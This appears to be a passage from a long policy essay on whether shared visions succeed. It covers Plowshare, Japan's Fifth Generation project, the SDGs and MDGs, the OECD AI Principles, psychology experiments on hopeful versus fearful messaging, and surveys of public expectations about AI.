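Critics of these programmes tend to blame the same few mistakes. One is that the people who would build the technology wrote the vision, though this doesn't fit every case. It was true of Plowshare, where Livermore's physicists looked for problems that a bomb could solve, and largely true of the Fifth Generation. But Eisenhower promoted nuclear power and was not going to build reactors, and many of the utilities that would run them thought Strauss's claims were nonsense. Chipmakers wrote their own roadmap, and it succeeded. Unlike Livermore, which did not need a customer for a harbour, they were paying for the work and had to sell the results.

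Planners also ignored some costs. In 1964 the AEC announced a projected price of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for one of 2 megatons. The larger explosive was 200 times as powerful for less than twice the price, which made enormous projects look like bargains. These prices left out the costs of evacuations, lawsuits and gas that nobody could sell. The Fifth Generation's planners stayed roughly within their limited budget, but they were wrong about what customers would want.

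The evidence that promoters generally treated criticism as disloyalty is weaker. The best of it comes from Alaska, where the state university had a $107,000 contract with the AEC to study Chariot's environmental effects and had given Teller an honorary degree. The biologist Les Viereck left the contract work in protest at AEC officials playing down the risks, and the university then declined to keep him on. A year later it fired another biologist, William Pruitt, who had resisted changes to his report and criticised the plan in public. This account comes from the University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes*. The university gave both men honorary doctorates in 1993.

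Elsewhere critics could speak freely, and they often won. In Pennsylvania, a gas company wanted to use a nuclear bomb to make an underground storage cavern. A local newspaper reported that the project would employ "2 to 4 men" if it succeeded. Residents questioned the planners for more than three hours at a public meeting in April 1968, and the company gave up within three months. The worst disasters James Scott describes required a public too weak to resist. The public's ability to resist Plowshare may explain why the program wasted money but never dug a canal.

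Plowshare had no agreed test of success or failure, so no result would end it. This explains the programme's long life better than the other three causes do. It also meant that Popper's method of correcting mistakes one at a time was hard to apply. Nuclear power had no official test either, but utilities could stop ordering reactors when they became too expensive, and they did. The Fifth Generation had an end date. Its engineers missed their most ambitious goals, spent one more year finishing and evaluating the work, and closed the project. Japan lost far less than it would have if the ministry had promised to continue until computers could reason.

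Defenders of visions can argue that all three programmes left something useful behind. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan itself, because leading experts had gathered the best information in the world, agreed on where computing was going and shared the result with industry. The project also trained engineers, but their training alone can't justify a cost of more than $4 million each. Chariot led to 42 environmental studies of the Cape Thompson region, which many people regard as the first environmental impact statement. The AEC commissioned them only after opponents pressed it to, so the critics deserve at least as much credit as the vision.

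Governments had failed to agree on international control of atomic energy before 1953. Eisenhower's offer of cheap power and new medicines gave poorer countries a reason to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would later inspect them. The promise was exaggerated, but a more honest one might have attracted fewer members.

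## Studies of goals that almost every government has endorsed

Atoms for Peace won over governments that agreed on little else, but every one of the United Nations' 193 member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in 2015 (UN India, *‘Shared blueprint for peace’*, 2026). The 17 goals and their 169 targets, most of them due by 2030, include ending extreme poverty, giving everyone clean water and protecting the oceans. Together they come close to describing a society, which Apollo and the chip industry's roadmap never did, and each government could see the others adopt them. If wide endorsement makes a vision effective, researchers should be able to find effects of the SDGs.

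### What governments did with the SDGs

In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues published an assessment in *Nature Sustainability* that covered more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs, published between 2016 and April 2021. A team of 61 scholars searched a large database of academic journals, discarded studies that barely dealt with politics, and read hundreds of the rest closely. They looked for three kinds of effect:

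- A discursive effect is a change in how people talk, such as a minister citing a goal in a speech.
- A normative effect is a change in laws, regulations or policies that is in line with the goals and happened because of them.
- An institutional effect is a new department, committee or programme for pursuing the goals, or the reorganisation of an old one.

Biermann and colleagues found that the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) had mostly affected what governments said. By the time of their assessment, 176 countries had presented reviews of their own progress at a UN forum, and some had set up bodies to coordinate ministries. But they found little evidence that governments, other than a few local authorities, had moved money towards the goals. Governments tended to pick the goals that matched what they were already doing. Paraguay's national plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before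 the SDGs, and the government never merged the two. Four years after the SDGs, South Africa adopted an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59% of the country's electricity in 2030.

Many of the underlying studies assumed that the goals had caused any government change after 2015 that fitted them. That assumption exaggerates the goals' influence, so the reviewers' finding of so little effect on laws and budgets is more convincing. But the review could still have missed an effect, because five years is a short time for changing a national budget, and a search of mainly English-language journals will overlook much of what happens in local government and in the poorest countries.

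More recent figures measure conditions in the world rather than what governments do. In July 2026, the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) reported that, of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were moving too slowly, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 level. The previous year's report had 35% on track and 18% going backwards, according to Xinhua's *UN report shows insufficient progress on SDGs* (2025). The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which works under the auspices of the UN Secretary-General, projects that the world will meet only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). This projection is compatible with the UN's 36%, since a target can make moderate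 progress and still not be met in time.

None of this shows whether the goals helped. The UN lists the spread of internet access, from 40% to 74% of the world's population since 2015, among the results that "transform lives at scale", but people would have bought smartphones without the goals. A country that misses a target may also have done much better than it would have without one. The network's report also says that most governments remain committed to the goals but that the United States has moved into active opposition. It could do so without breaking any law. Foreign aid from all donors fell by a record 23% in 2025.

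### Did progress speed up after 2000?

Researchers have had longer to study the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which preceded the SDGs. Clemens, Moss and Kenny's *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations* reports that 147 heads of state and government unanimously adopted the declaration they were based on in September 2000. The eight goals, due in 2015, were mostly about poverty, health and education in developing countries.

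Researchers usually look for an effect with a before-and-after comparison. They measure how fast things were improving before 2000, assume that pace would have continued, and compare the projection with what happened. Suppose a country's death rate for children under five was 100 per 1,000 births in 2000 and had been falling by 2% a year. At that pace it would reach 74 in 2015. If it fell by 4% a year instead, it would reach 54, and the researchers would credit the faster progress with saving 20 children in every 1,000 born that year.

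McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) did this in *Change of Pace* for up to 154 developing countries, depending on the data. The table gives their main estimates. The estimates for deaths and schooling come from their later update, Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, and the rest come from the original paper.

| Outcome | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
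| Deaths of children under five | 9.7 to 18.7 million fewer |
| Deaths from HIV/AIDS | 7.7 million fewer |
| Deaths from tuberculosis | about 3.2 million fewer |
| Deaths of mothers | 0.4 to 0.7 million fewer |
| Children finishing primary school | at least 74 million more |
| People in extreme poverty (2013) | 471 million fewer |
| People with improved sanitation | 19 million more |
| People with improved drinking water | 99 million fewer |
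| Undernourished people | 169 million more |

About two-thirds of the lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa. Progress on hunger sped up in the average country but slowed in several of the most populous ones, so more people were left hungry than the old trend implied. Results were worst for the environment. Only 37 of 150 countries improved their record on forest cover, mostly by a little, and developing countries as a whole lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest in 15 years. Environmental protection was almost left out of the goals. Mark Malloch Brown, who ran the UN Development Programme at the time, later recalled that the list had already gone to the printers when he passed the head of the UN's environment programme in a corridor and realised that the environment was missing.

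### How a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Progress may have sped up before the goals existed. Suppose a country improved by 1% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by 3% a year from then on. Its average for the 1990s would be 2%, so progress would seem to have sped up after 2000 even though the rate had not changed since 1995. To address this problem, McArthur and Rasmussen repeated their calculation with 1996 to 2001 as the baseline, which lowered their estimate of children's lives saved from 18.7 million to 9.7 million.

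Revisions to the figures can be as large as the effect being measured. In 2010 the UN estimated that the 2009 death rate for children under five in developing countries was 66 per 1,000. By 2015 it had revised that estimate to 58. Other causes can also coincide with a goal. Nearly half of the reduction in extreme poverty was in India, where economic growth is a likelier explanation than the UN declaration. The comparison can also understate a goal's effect, since a goal that only prevented a slowdown would appear to have done nothing.

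Comparing countries that adopted a goal with similar countries that refused would avoid some of these problems, but practically every country adopted the MDGs, so there is no comparison group. The effect of endorsing a vision becomes harder to measure as more governments endorse it.

In *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, Friedman (2013) looked for the year between 1992 and 2008 when the trend in each of 19 MDG indicators most likely changed, and did the same for some indicators outside the goals. About half of the MDG indicators showed no change in trend. Progress on about a third, including child mortality, sped up before 2001. Only one, the debt payments of poor countries, showed consistently faster progress after that. Nearly all the indicators outside the goals showed no change in trend, so the earlier acceleration probably didn't just reflect a general improvement.

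Friedman's explanation is that the summit in 2000 combined campaigns that were already running. For example, a World Summit for Children had set ten-year goals for health and education in 1990. If so, the earlier, narrower goals may well have worked, and putting them into one broad declaration added little. Officials may also have chosen indicators that were already improving, to avoid embarrassment in 2015.

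McArthur and Rasmussen object to the focus on the year in which progress began to speed up. They think it matters more that progress settled at a higher rate, since a speed-up that began in 1995 might have petered out. Their objection on HIV is stronger. Friedman measured how many young people were infected and found a turning point before the goals. But antiretroviral drugs keep infected people alive, so deaths are a better measure of success, and large international treatment programmes began only in the early 2000s. McArthur managed the UN project that advised on how to meet the MDGs, so he is not a neutral party. He and Rasmussen disclose this, and say plainly that they do not test whether the goals caused anything.

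The declaration itself can hardly explain the differences between targets, because governments had endorsed all of them equally. Health had new organisations with money, which sanitation and hunger mostly lacked. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria made its first grants in 2003, the year the United States launched its own AIDS programme. AIDS drugs had also become far cheaper. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a charity a year's treatment for $350, when brand-name drugs had cost more than $10,000. The goals may have helped to raise the money, but AIDS activists were already demanding it.

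### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up the first intergovernmental standard on AI before the current boom. Forty-two countries adopted its principles in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, becoming one of ten adherents from outside the OECD. With the 38 OECD members, that makes 48 governments. The G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a version of the principles in June 2019.

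The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. It is not legally binding, but adherents are expected to do their best to follow it. Under a provision added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override or shut down, "as needed", AI systems that risk causing undue harm. A government can agree to this without deciding what counts as undue harm or who would order the override or shutdown.

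The OECD does some follow-up. Twice a year it asks national officials what their governments are doing about AI, and it publishes the answers in a database. It also reported to ministers on the first five years. The next report is due by 2029, and later ones may be up to ten years apart. According to the OECD (2024), 41 of the 46 governments then adhering to the principles had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Most governments that answered a questionnaire said adherence had been useful. Their main complaint was that the principles were hard to turn into practical measures.

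The rise in national strategies is another before-and-after comparison, and a weak one, because AI improved enormously in those years. The OECD's database allows a slightly better test. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives, which need not be laws, from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them, or about 18 each, compared with about 7 for each of the other jurisdictions. But adherents are richer on average and have larger civil services, and they may be more diligent about filling in their own organisation's survey.

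To show that adherence changed laws, a researcher would have to compare legislation before and after 2019 in countries that adhered and in similar countries that did not. The OECD's surveys and questionnaire do not make this comparison, so its report is no evidence of such an effect. Countries can also make binding AI rules without adhering. China, which is not among the 48 adherents, did so for generative AI in 2023, before the European Union passed its AI Act.

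*How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, an article on the OECD's website, advises governments to begin by identifying shared values. Another article there, which introduced a policy toolkit in June 2026, concedes that "the hardest part is rarely agreeing on principles". According to that article, governments lack examples of how others put the principles into practice, which the OECD designed the toolkit to supply.

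### Why everyone could sign

A more demanding text will usually get fewer signatures. Suppose the most reluctant of 100 governments will accept a burden of at most 1, the next at most 2, and so on up to 100. A text that requires a burden of 1 gets all 100 signatures and a total effort of 100. A text that requires 50 gets only 51 signatures but a total effort of 2,550. A text that requires 100 gets one signature, and the total is again 100. A campaigner who judged these texts by the number of signatures would choose the first, which achieves about 4% as much as the second.

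In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments keep most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway.

The SDGs differ slightly because ending poverty everywhere is an ambitious goal. Every government could sign because none had to take any particular action. Governments could also find their existing programmes among the 169 targets. The targets are not ranked, so they give little help to an official who has to choose between economic growth and a smaller coal industry. MacAskill hoped a positive vision would solve this problem of setting priorities.

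Governments do not always have to weaken an agreement this much to gain broad membership. The Montreal Protocol bound almost every government, but it restricted trade with outsiders and paid poorer countries to comply. In the example above, such measures would raise the burden each government will accept. A strict text with 51 signatures may also be worth less than calculated if one country outside the agreement could undo everyone else's work.

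### What later negotiators and campaigners can use

Defenders of broad declarations reply that critics judge such texts too early. People can quote an agreed text for decades, including against the governments that signed it. In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding. Soviet leaders mainly wanted recognition of the borders of Eastern Europe, and accepted some human rights provisions in return. Within 18 months, dissidents in Moscow and Prague had founded groups to hold their governments to those provisions. The authorities imprisoned many of these dissidents, and historians still disagree about how much the text contributed to the end of communist rule.

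Biermann and colleagues found campaigners using the SDGs in a similar way, particularly in some African countries. But governments and companies can quote the goals too. Paraguay's government worked on the goals mostly with agricultural businesses and gave civil society groups no meaningful role.

The OECD principles are a clearer example, and one that did end up in binding law. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, which would have needed constant updating. The final Act instead adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, as did the Council of Europe's convention on AI. This spared negotiators in both places some argument and left companies with one fewer definition to deal with. But the definition was the most technical passage in the OECD's text, and two governments that wanted opposite futures could both have used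 it.

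## Experiments on hopeful and frightening messages

Most experiments on hopeful and frightening messages concern climate change, health or terrorism. Only a few concern AI.

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If d is 0.2, about 58% of the higher-scoring group are above the other group's average, compared with about 69% if d is 0.5.

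### Which futures people support

*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) examined which features of an imagined society go with support for creating it. In eight studies, 595 participants imagined life in 2050 after a particular change, for example if governments had dealt with climate change, legalised marijuana or relaxed abortion laws, or if a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, and in people's character and values. They also gave their present views, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician.

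Expectations about how warm and moral people would be were the only ones consistently linked to those views across topics. Expectations about technology or crime were not. If the same is true of AI, essays about cured diseases and cheap energy may win fewer supporters than their writers hope, unless they also describe how people would treat one another. But Bain and colleagues measured participants' expectations without varying them, so the views may have shaped the expectations. Someone who already wanted legal marijuana, for example, may have imagined a kinder society for that reason.

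*Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025), a review drawing on later research in several countries, reports that people often expect humanity to become more capable while communities grow weaker. Unger's unsympathetic critic describes a similar future, with a basic income and AI companions. The review also reports that imagining society's future consistently motivates people to do things they think will hold communities together.

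### Imagining a utopia

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested whether thinking about an ideal society makes people more willing to change their own. The study recruited 201 Americans online and divided them into four groups. Three groups wrote descriptions of an ideal society. One of these then answered questions about that society, and another answered questions about the present one. The fourth group skipped the writing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things like donate money, volunteer or talk to their families about the need for change.

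The people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 for willingness to act, against 4.34 for the rest (d = 0.34). They were also less satisfied with their society (d = 0.45) and less likely to think its system was fair (d = 0.50), but no more inclined to escape into daydreams. A second experiment, with 197 people, had similar results. Fernando and colleagues' combined estimate for willingness to act is higher, at d = 0.66, but it includes surveys in which people who liked thinking about utopias also tended to want to act. Those people might have wanted to act anyway, so 0.34 is a better guide to the effect of describing a utopia.

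Each participant invented their own utopia. If one described small farming villages and another full automation, both could have become more willing to act, but towards opposite goals. The experiments therefore support the claim that visions mobilise people, but they don't test whether a shared vision helps people coordinate. Thinking about utopia also reduced faith in the present system at least as much as it raised willingness to improve it, and that loss of faith might be as useful to an opportunist as to a reformer.

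Panayiotou's doctoral thesis, *(Im)possible Worlds* (2020), found that the effect of imagining an ideal society rather than a realistic one can depend on people's politics. It made liberals more critical of the existing system and conservatives more supportive of it. Shortly before the American election of 2016 and the British election of 2017, however, it made people on both sides more critical. The thesis also tested Popper's idea that utopianism leads to violence. In two studies, people with idealistic beliefs about social change were more willing to justify verbal and physical violence against other groups. Three further studies gave this link only partial experimental support, so Popper's claim remains plausible but unproven at the level of individual psychology.

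### Hope against fear

Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, compared hopeful and frightening futures directly. Their participants were Americans who accepted that human activity was at least partly responsible for climate change. One group imagined and described a future in which society had dealt with the problem, another described a future in which it had not, and a third went straight to the questions. The second study added a group who wrote about the state of the Earth today. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they intended to take actions such as signing petitions, protesting and using less energy. These were the average ratings:

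| Group | First study (413 people) | Second study (444 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagined a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Wrote about the present | – | 3.93 |
| Wrote nothing | 3.63 | 3.35 |

In the first study, imagining a good future raised intentions by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with writing nothing. In the second, whose predictions Daysh and colleagues registered in advance, it had no reliable overall effect. The task increased hope but reduced fear, and people who felt more of either intended to do more, so they think the two effects cancelled out. Intentions correlated much more strongly with fear (0.48) than with hope (0.18).

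The second study is weak evidence for the benefit of fear, because people who wrote about the present scored almost exactly the same as those who imagined a catastrophe. Perhaps thinking about climate change for a few minutes is enough to raise intentions, and imagining a catastrophe adds nothing. The first study had no group that wrote about the present, so part of the apparent benefit of hope may also have come from spending five minutes on the subject.

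The review *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* is more favorable to hopeful messages. It reports that imagining a sustainable future has raised people's intentions to protect the environment in several experiments, but that the effect depends on whether they like the future they imagine. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because some people's ideal is a life without work and others would hate it.

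### When fantasies reduce effort

Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, argued that people who picture a success vividly enough start to enjoy it, and relax as if they had already achieved it. They ran four experiments with American students:

1. In the first, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then pictured everyone admiring them, while the other half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second (d of roughly 0.3).
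2. In the second, 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, and those who imagined things going badly rated it at 2.75 (d of about 0.6).
3. In the third, students imagined either a wonderful week or simply the week ahead. The first group felt less energetic (d of about 0.9). A week later, the 40 students who came back reported how well they had coped, and the first group averaged 5.74 against 6.57 for the other (d of about 0.6).
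4. In the fourth, 80 students arrived without having eaten or drunk for at least four hours, and the experimenters left some of them thirsty. Fantasies lowered energy more when they satisfied the most pressing need, which was water for the thirsty and good grades for the rest.

Only the third experiment followed people outside the laboratory, and it relied on their own reports. Both averages are also strangely high for a scale that ends at 7 and on which students reported, among other things, whether they felt pressed for time. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a pleasant fantasy can lower people's energy for a while. But daydreaming about shoes is very different from wanting a better society, partly because improving a society requires persuading other people.

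Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, tried to find the same effect in a whole country. They used a computer to count certain kinds of words and gave each text a score:

(positive emotion − negative emotion) + (future tense − past tense)

Sevincer and colleagues first scored how positive 99 *USA Today* articles about the financial crisis were, using one article for each week from August 2007 to June 2009. After more positive articles, the Dow Jones share index tended to fall over the following week. The standardised coefficient was −0.26, so the score accounted for about 7% of the variation. The link was weaker a month later, at −0.18, and could more easily have been chance. They then scored 21 inaugural addresses by American presidents from 1933 to 2009. The more positive the address, the worse the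 economy did over the next four years, as measured by output and unemployment, with a coefficient of −0.55.

The score is a crude measure of idealised thinking. In one of Sevincer and colleagues' examples, an article warns that consumers "will also be in for a shock", and the word "will" counts towards positive thinking about the future. Human raters agreed with the computer fairly well on the speeches (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on the articles (0.49). Any simple link between cheerful newspapers and falling shares should also disappear, because investors would have a strong incentive to trade on it.

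An alternative explanation for the result on speeches is that presidents speak gravely in a slump, after which the economy recovers, and cheerfully in a boom, after which it slows. Sevincer and colleagues checked for this and found that the economy's record over the previous four years did not predict a speech's tone. The result also held when they left out Roosevelt's 1933 address. But 21 speeches are too few to rule out many other explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish a cause.

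*(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2024) found a link in the other direction in a far larger analysis. Across 193 million pages of American local newspapers, more positive economic news predicted faster growth. Both results could be true, because this study measured sentiment in general rather than idealised pictures of the future. But anyone who cites the 21 speeches as evidence that national optimism harms economies should also mention this study.

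### Mental contrasting

Gabriele Oettingen, who co-wrote both studies that found harm from positive fantasies, also proposed a remedy she calls mental contrasting. A person names a wish, imagines the best result, and then imagines the main obstacle. A student might picture a good grade and then the friends who will want to go out the night before the exam. The order matters because picturing the grade first leads the student to see the friends as an obstacle to it.

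In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (2005), Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues found that after mental contrasting, people who think they can overcome the obstacle commit themselves to the goal, and those who don't tend to give up the wish. The same happened when people imagined a bad future and contrasted it with the good things about the present that stood in its way. In 2021 Guoxia Wang and colleagues combined 21 studies that paired mental contrasting with a plan of the form "if the obstacle appears, I will do this". On average, the exercise improved people's progress towards their goals by about a third of a standard deviation.

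This could reconcile the findings about utopias with those about fantasies, if people who imagine an ideal society automatically compare it with their own. Fernando and colleagues tested the idea in their second experiment. Some people described only a utopia, some described a utopia and then present society, and some described the two in the opposite order. One control group described only their ordinary lives, and another described only present society. Describing the utopia first made people more willing to act, whether or not they then described the present, but describing the present first did not. The effect of order fits the theory, but the explicit comparison added nothing to imagining the utopia alone. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people had already made the comparison in their heads. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

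In the assurance game, each developer's chance of success depends on whether the other holds back. A developer that used mental contrasting to picture a safe future and then its least trustworthy rival might sensibly give up on the shared vision. Doing the exercise alone isn't enough when the obstacles depend on other people, because each party first has to learn what the others intend.

### Frightening people into better habits

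Public health campaigners have used fear for decades, and psychologists have debated its effectiveness for almost as long. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say that frightened people become defensive and that fear appeals work only in rare cases, while supporters say that such appeals improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

The most thorough review supports the view that fear appeals work. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to compare people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of d = 0.29. They worked better when the message also assured people that they could do something about the danger (d = 0.43, against 0.21 without the assurance). They also worked better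 for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits people had to keep up. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Averaging results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour can make fear look more useful than it is, because attitudes are the easiest of the three to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to vaccination. Similarly, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, found that threatening messages frightened drivers but did not reliably make them drive more safely.

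The largest experiment to include both a frightening message and an action that took effort ran in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes the data, which 258 researchers collected from about 59,500 eligible participants. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. One was a gloomy account of its effects, and another described problems that people had solved by acting together, such as the damage to the ozone layer.

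Each participant answered questions about belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a post about reducing emissions. They could then choose to do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for ones that fitted a rule. For every page a participant finished, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other approach, but it reduced the number of trees planted. None of the 11 approaches, including the one about past successes, increased tree planting. The effects on opinions were small. Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a child they knew, for the child to read as an adult.

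Sharing a post takes a second and lets people pass their alarm on, whereas searching for numbers takes patience. Gloom may have made the effort feel pointless, or it may have left people too upset to concentrate on a dull task. In the second case, it might not make them less willing to vote or protest. Somebody who judged a campaign by how widely people shared it would have picked the message that led to fewer trees. Social media companies and politicians can easily see how often people share a message, but they seldom see what those people do afterwards.

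*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reported a later American experiment that compared 17 approaches. Exercises in which people imagined the future motivated the widest range of actions, a more encouraging result than the earlier findings. Telling people their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies often recommend, failed to change behaviour. Much of the evidence was again based on what people said they would do.

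### Death, terrorism and support for a president

The claim about opportunists needs evidence that fear makes people support a leader, and the most famous experiments on this concern George W. Bush. In 2004 Mark Landau and colleagues published four studies, mostly of American students. In the first, students who had written about their own death supported Bush and his policies against terrorism more than a control group did. In the second, thoughts of death came to mind more easily after students were shown words related to the attacks of 11 September 2001, flashed too briefly to notice. The third found that reminders of death or the attacks raised support for Bush. In the fourth, shortly before the 2004 election, reminders of death made students like Bush more and his opponent, John Kerry, less.

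Landau and colleagues explained these results with terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge that they will die by clinging to their culture's view of the world. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their country and admire leaders who declare it great. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average effect equivalent to d = 0.75, which is large for social psychology.

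The Many Labs 4 project then tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments. In the original, published by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues in 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the pro-American writer. Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, had found no such effect, whether the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers or designed the details themselves.

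Armand Chatard and colleagues, including one of the theory's founders, objected to an earlier version of the analysis. They said that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that the effect appeared among larger laboratories that had followed expert advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data under many rules for including participants, and found little support for the effect under almost all of them.

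This failure directly undermines the 1994 result and makes the average of 0.75 hard to believe. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so an average of published results can be high even if the true effect is close to zero. The failure also weakens the explanation Landau and colleagues gave, since writing about death apparently doesn't reliably make students defend their country.

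But nobody in Many Labs 4 rated a president or read about terrorism. A reminder of the September 11 attacks makes people think about death, but also about an enemy and the man who was commanding the response in 2004. Those reminders could have raised support for Bush even if terror management theory is wrong. The failed replication also isn't evidence about presidents' ratings after real attacks, which come from opinion polls. The finding of the Bush experiments is still plausible, but it comes from small groups of students and concerns one president at one unusual time, so it needs a large replication of its own. Even if it held up, support for a president after an attack isn't by itself evidence of opportunism, because the president may be responding well.

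### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which was considerably higher throughout. This is evidence against the argument, made by some critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

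So, at least in the short run, worrying about one AI risk does not make people worry less about another. That is mildly encouraging for coalitions like the one behind the pro-human AI principles, whose members worry about different things. The experiments did not test whether frightened readers were more willing to follow a demagogue, or whether hopeful readers would act to bring about the benefits they had read about.

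Future experiments should measure hope and fear separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, asked respondents to rate AI from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and also to cause a disaster would presumably choose the middle, as would someone with no opinion. Such mixed views seem to be common, since many survey respondents in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. If hope and fear about AI work as they did in Daysh and colleagues' climate studies, a message that raised both could make people much more willing to act without changing the average on the single scale.

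### From a few minutes' reading to years of policy

People do less than they intend to. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, a change in intentions of d = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of 0.36, a little over half as much. At that ratio, the 0.34 that Fernando and colleagues found for utopian thinking would become a change in behaviour of about 0.19. If 10% of people would have volunteered for a cause anyway, and willingness to volunteer follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 14%. Most movements would welcome four more volunteers for every ten, provided that the new ones stayed.

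The effects of hopeful and frightening messages may not last, because the effects of political messages often fade quickly. In early 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let political scientists choose at random where and when to run about $2 million of his television and radio advertising. Alan Gerber and colleagues found that the television advertisements raised his support considerably, but that most of the effect had gone within a week or so. Political rivals also answer each other's messages. In experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, people who received equally strong arguments from both sides often ended up near where they had started. A participant who spends five minutes imagining a green utopia doesn't hear opposing messages, such as a reply from the coal industry.

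For these reasons, a vision could have less effect in politics than in an experiment, but it could also have more. Chip companies paid their engineers to keep returning to the industry's roadmap for more than twenty years. No experiment has exposed people to a vision for that long or given them a budget for carrying it out. A vision can also affect policy by influencing a few hundred officials, whatever its effect on the average citizen, and online samples include hardly any officials.

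The experiments that come closest to testing how a shared vision might work are coordination games, which don't present players with a vision of the future. In 1992 Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs of students play a version of one such game, the assurance game, for money. Without communication, the students almost always settled for the safe option and the lower payoff. When both players could announce their choice beforehand, they reached the better outcome about nine times in ten, although nothing bound them to keep their word. But each student had only one partner and two options, and announced only their next move, whereas a government that endorses a picture of 2050 tells its rivals much less about what it will do this year.

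## Surveys and documents: is there a shared vision for AI?

Governments can't agree on a vision of 2050 until many people want something like it. Pollsters have asked about AI for years, but mostly about what people expect or how they feel. A few researchers have also studied the futures that companies and campaigners describe in writing.

### What people expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

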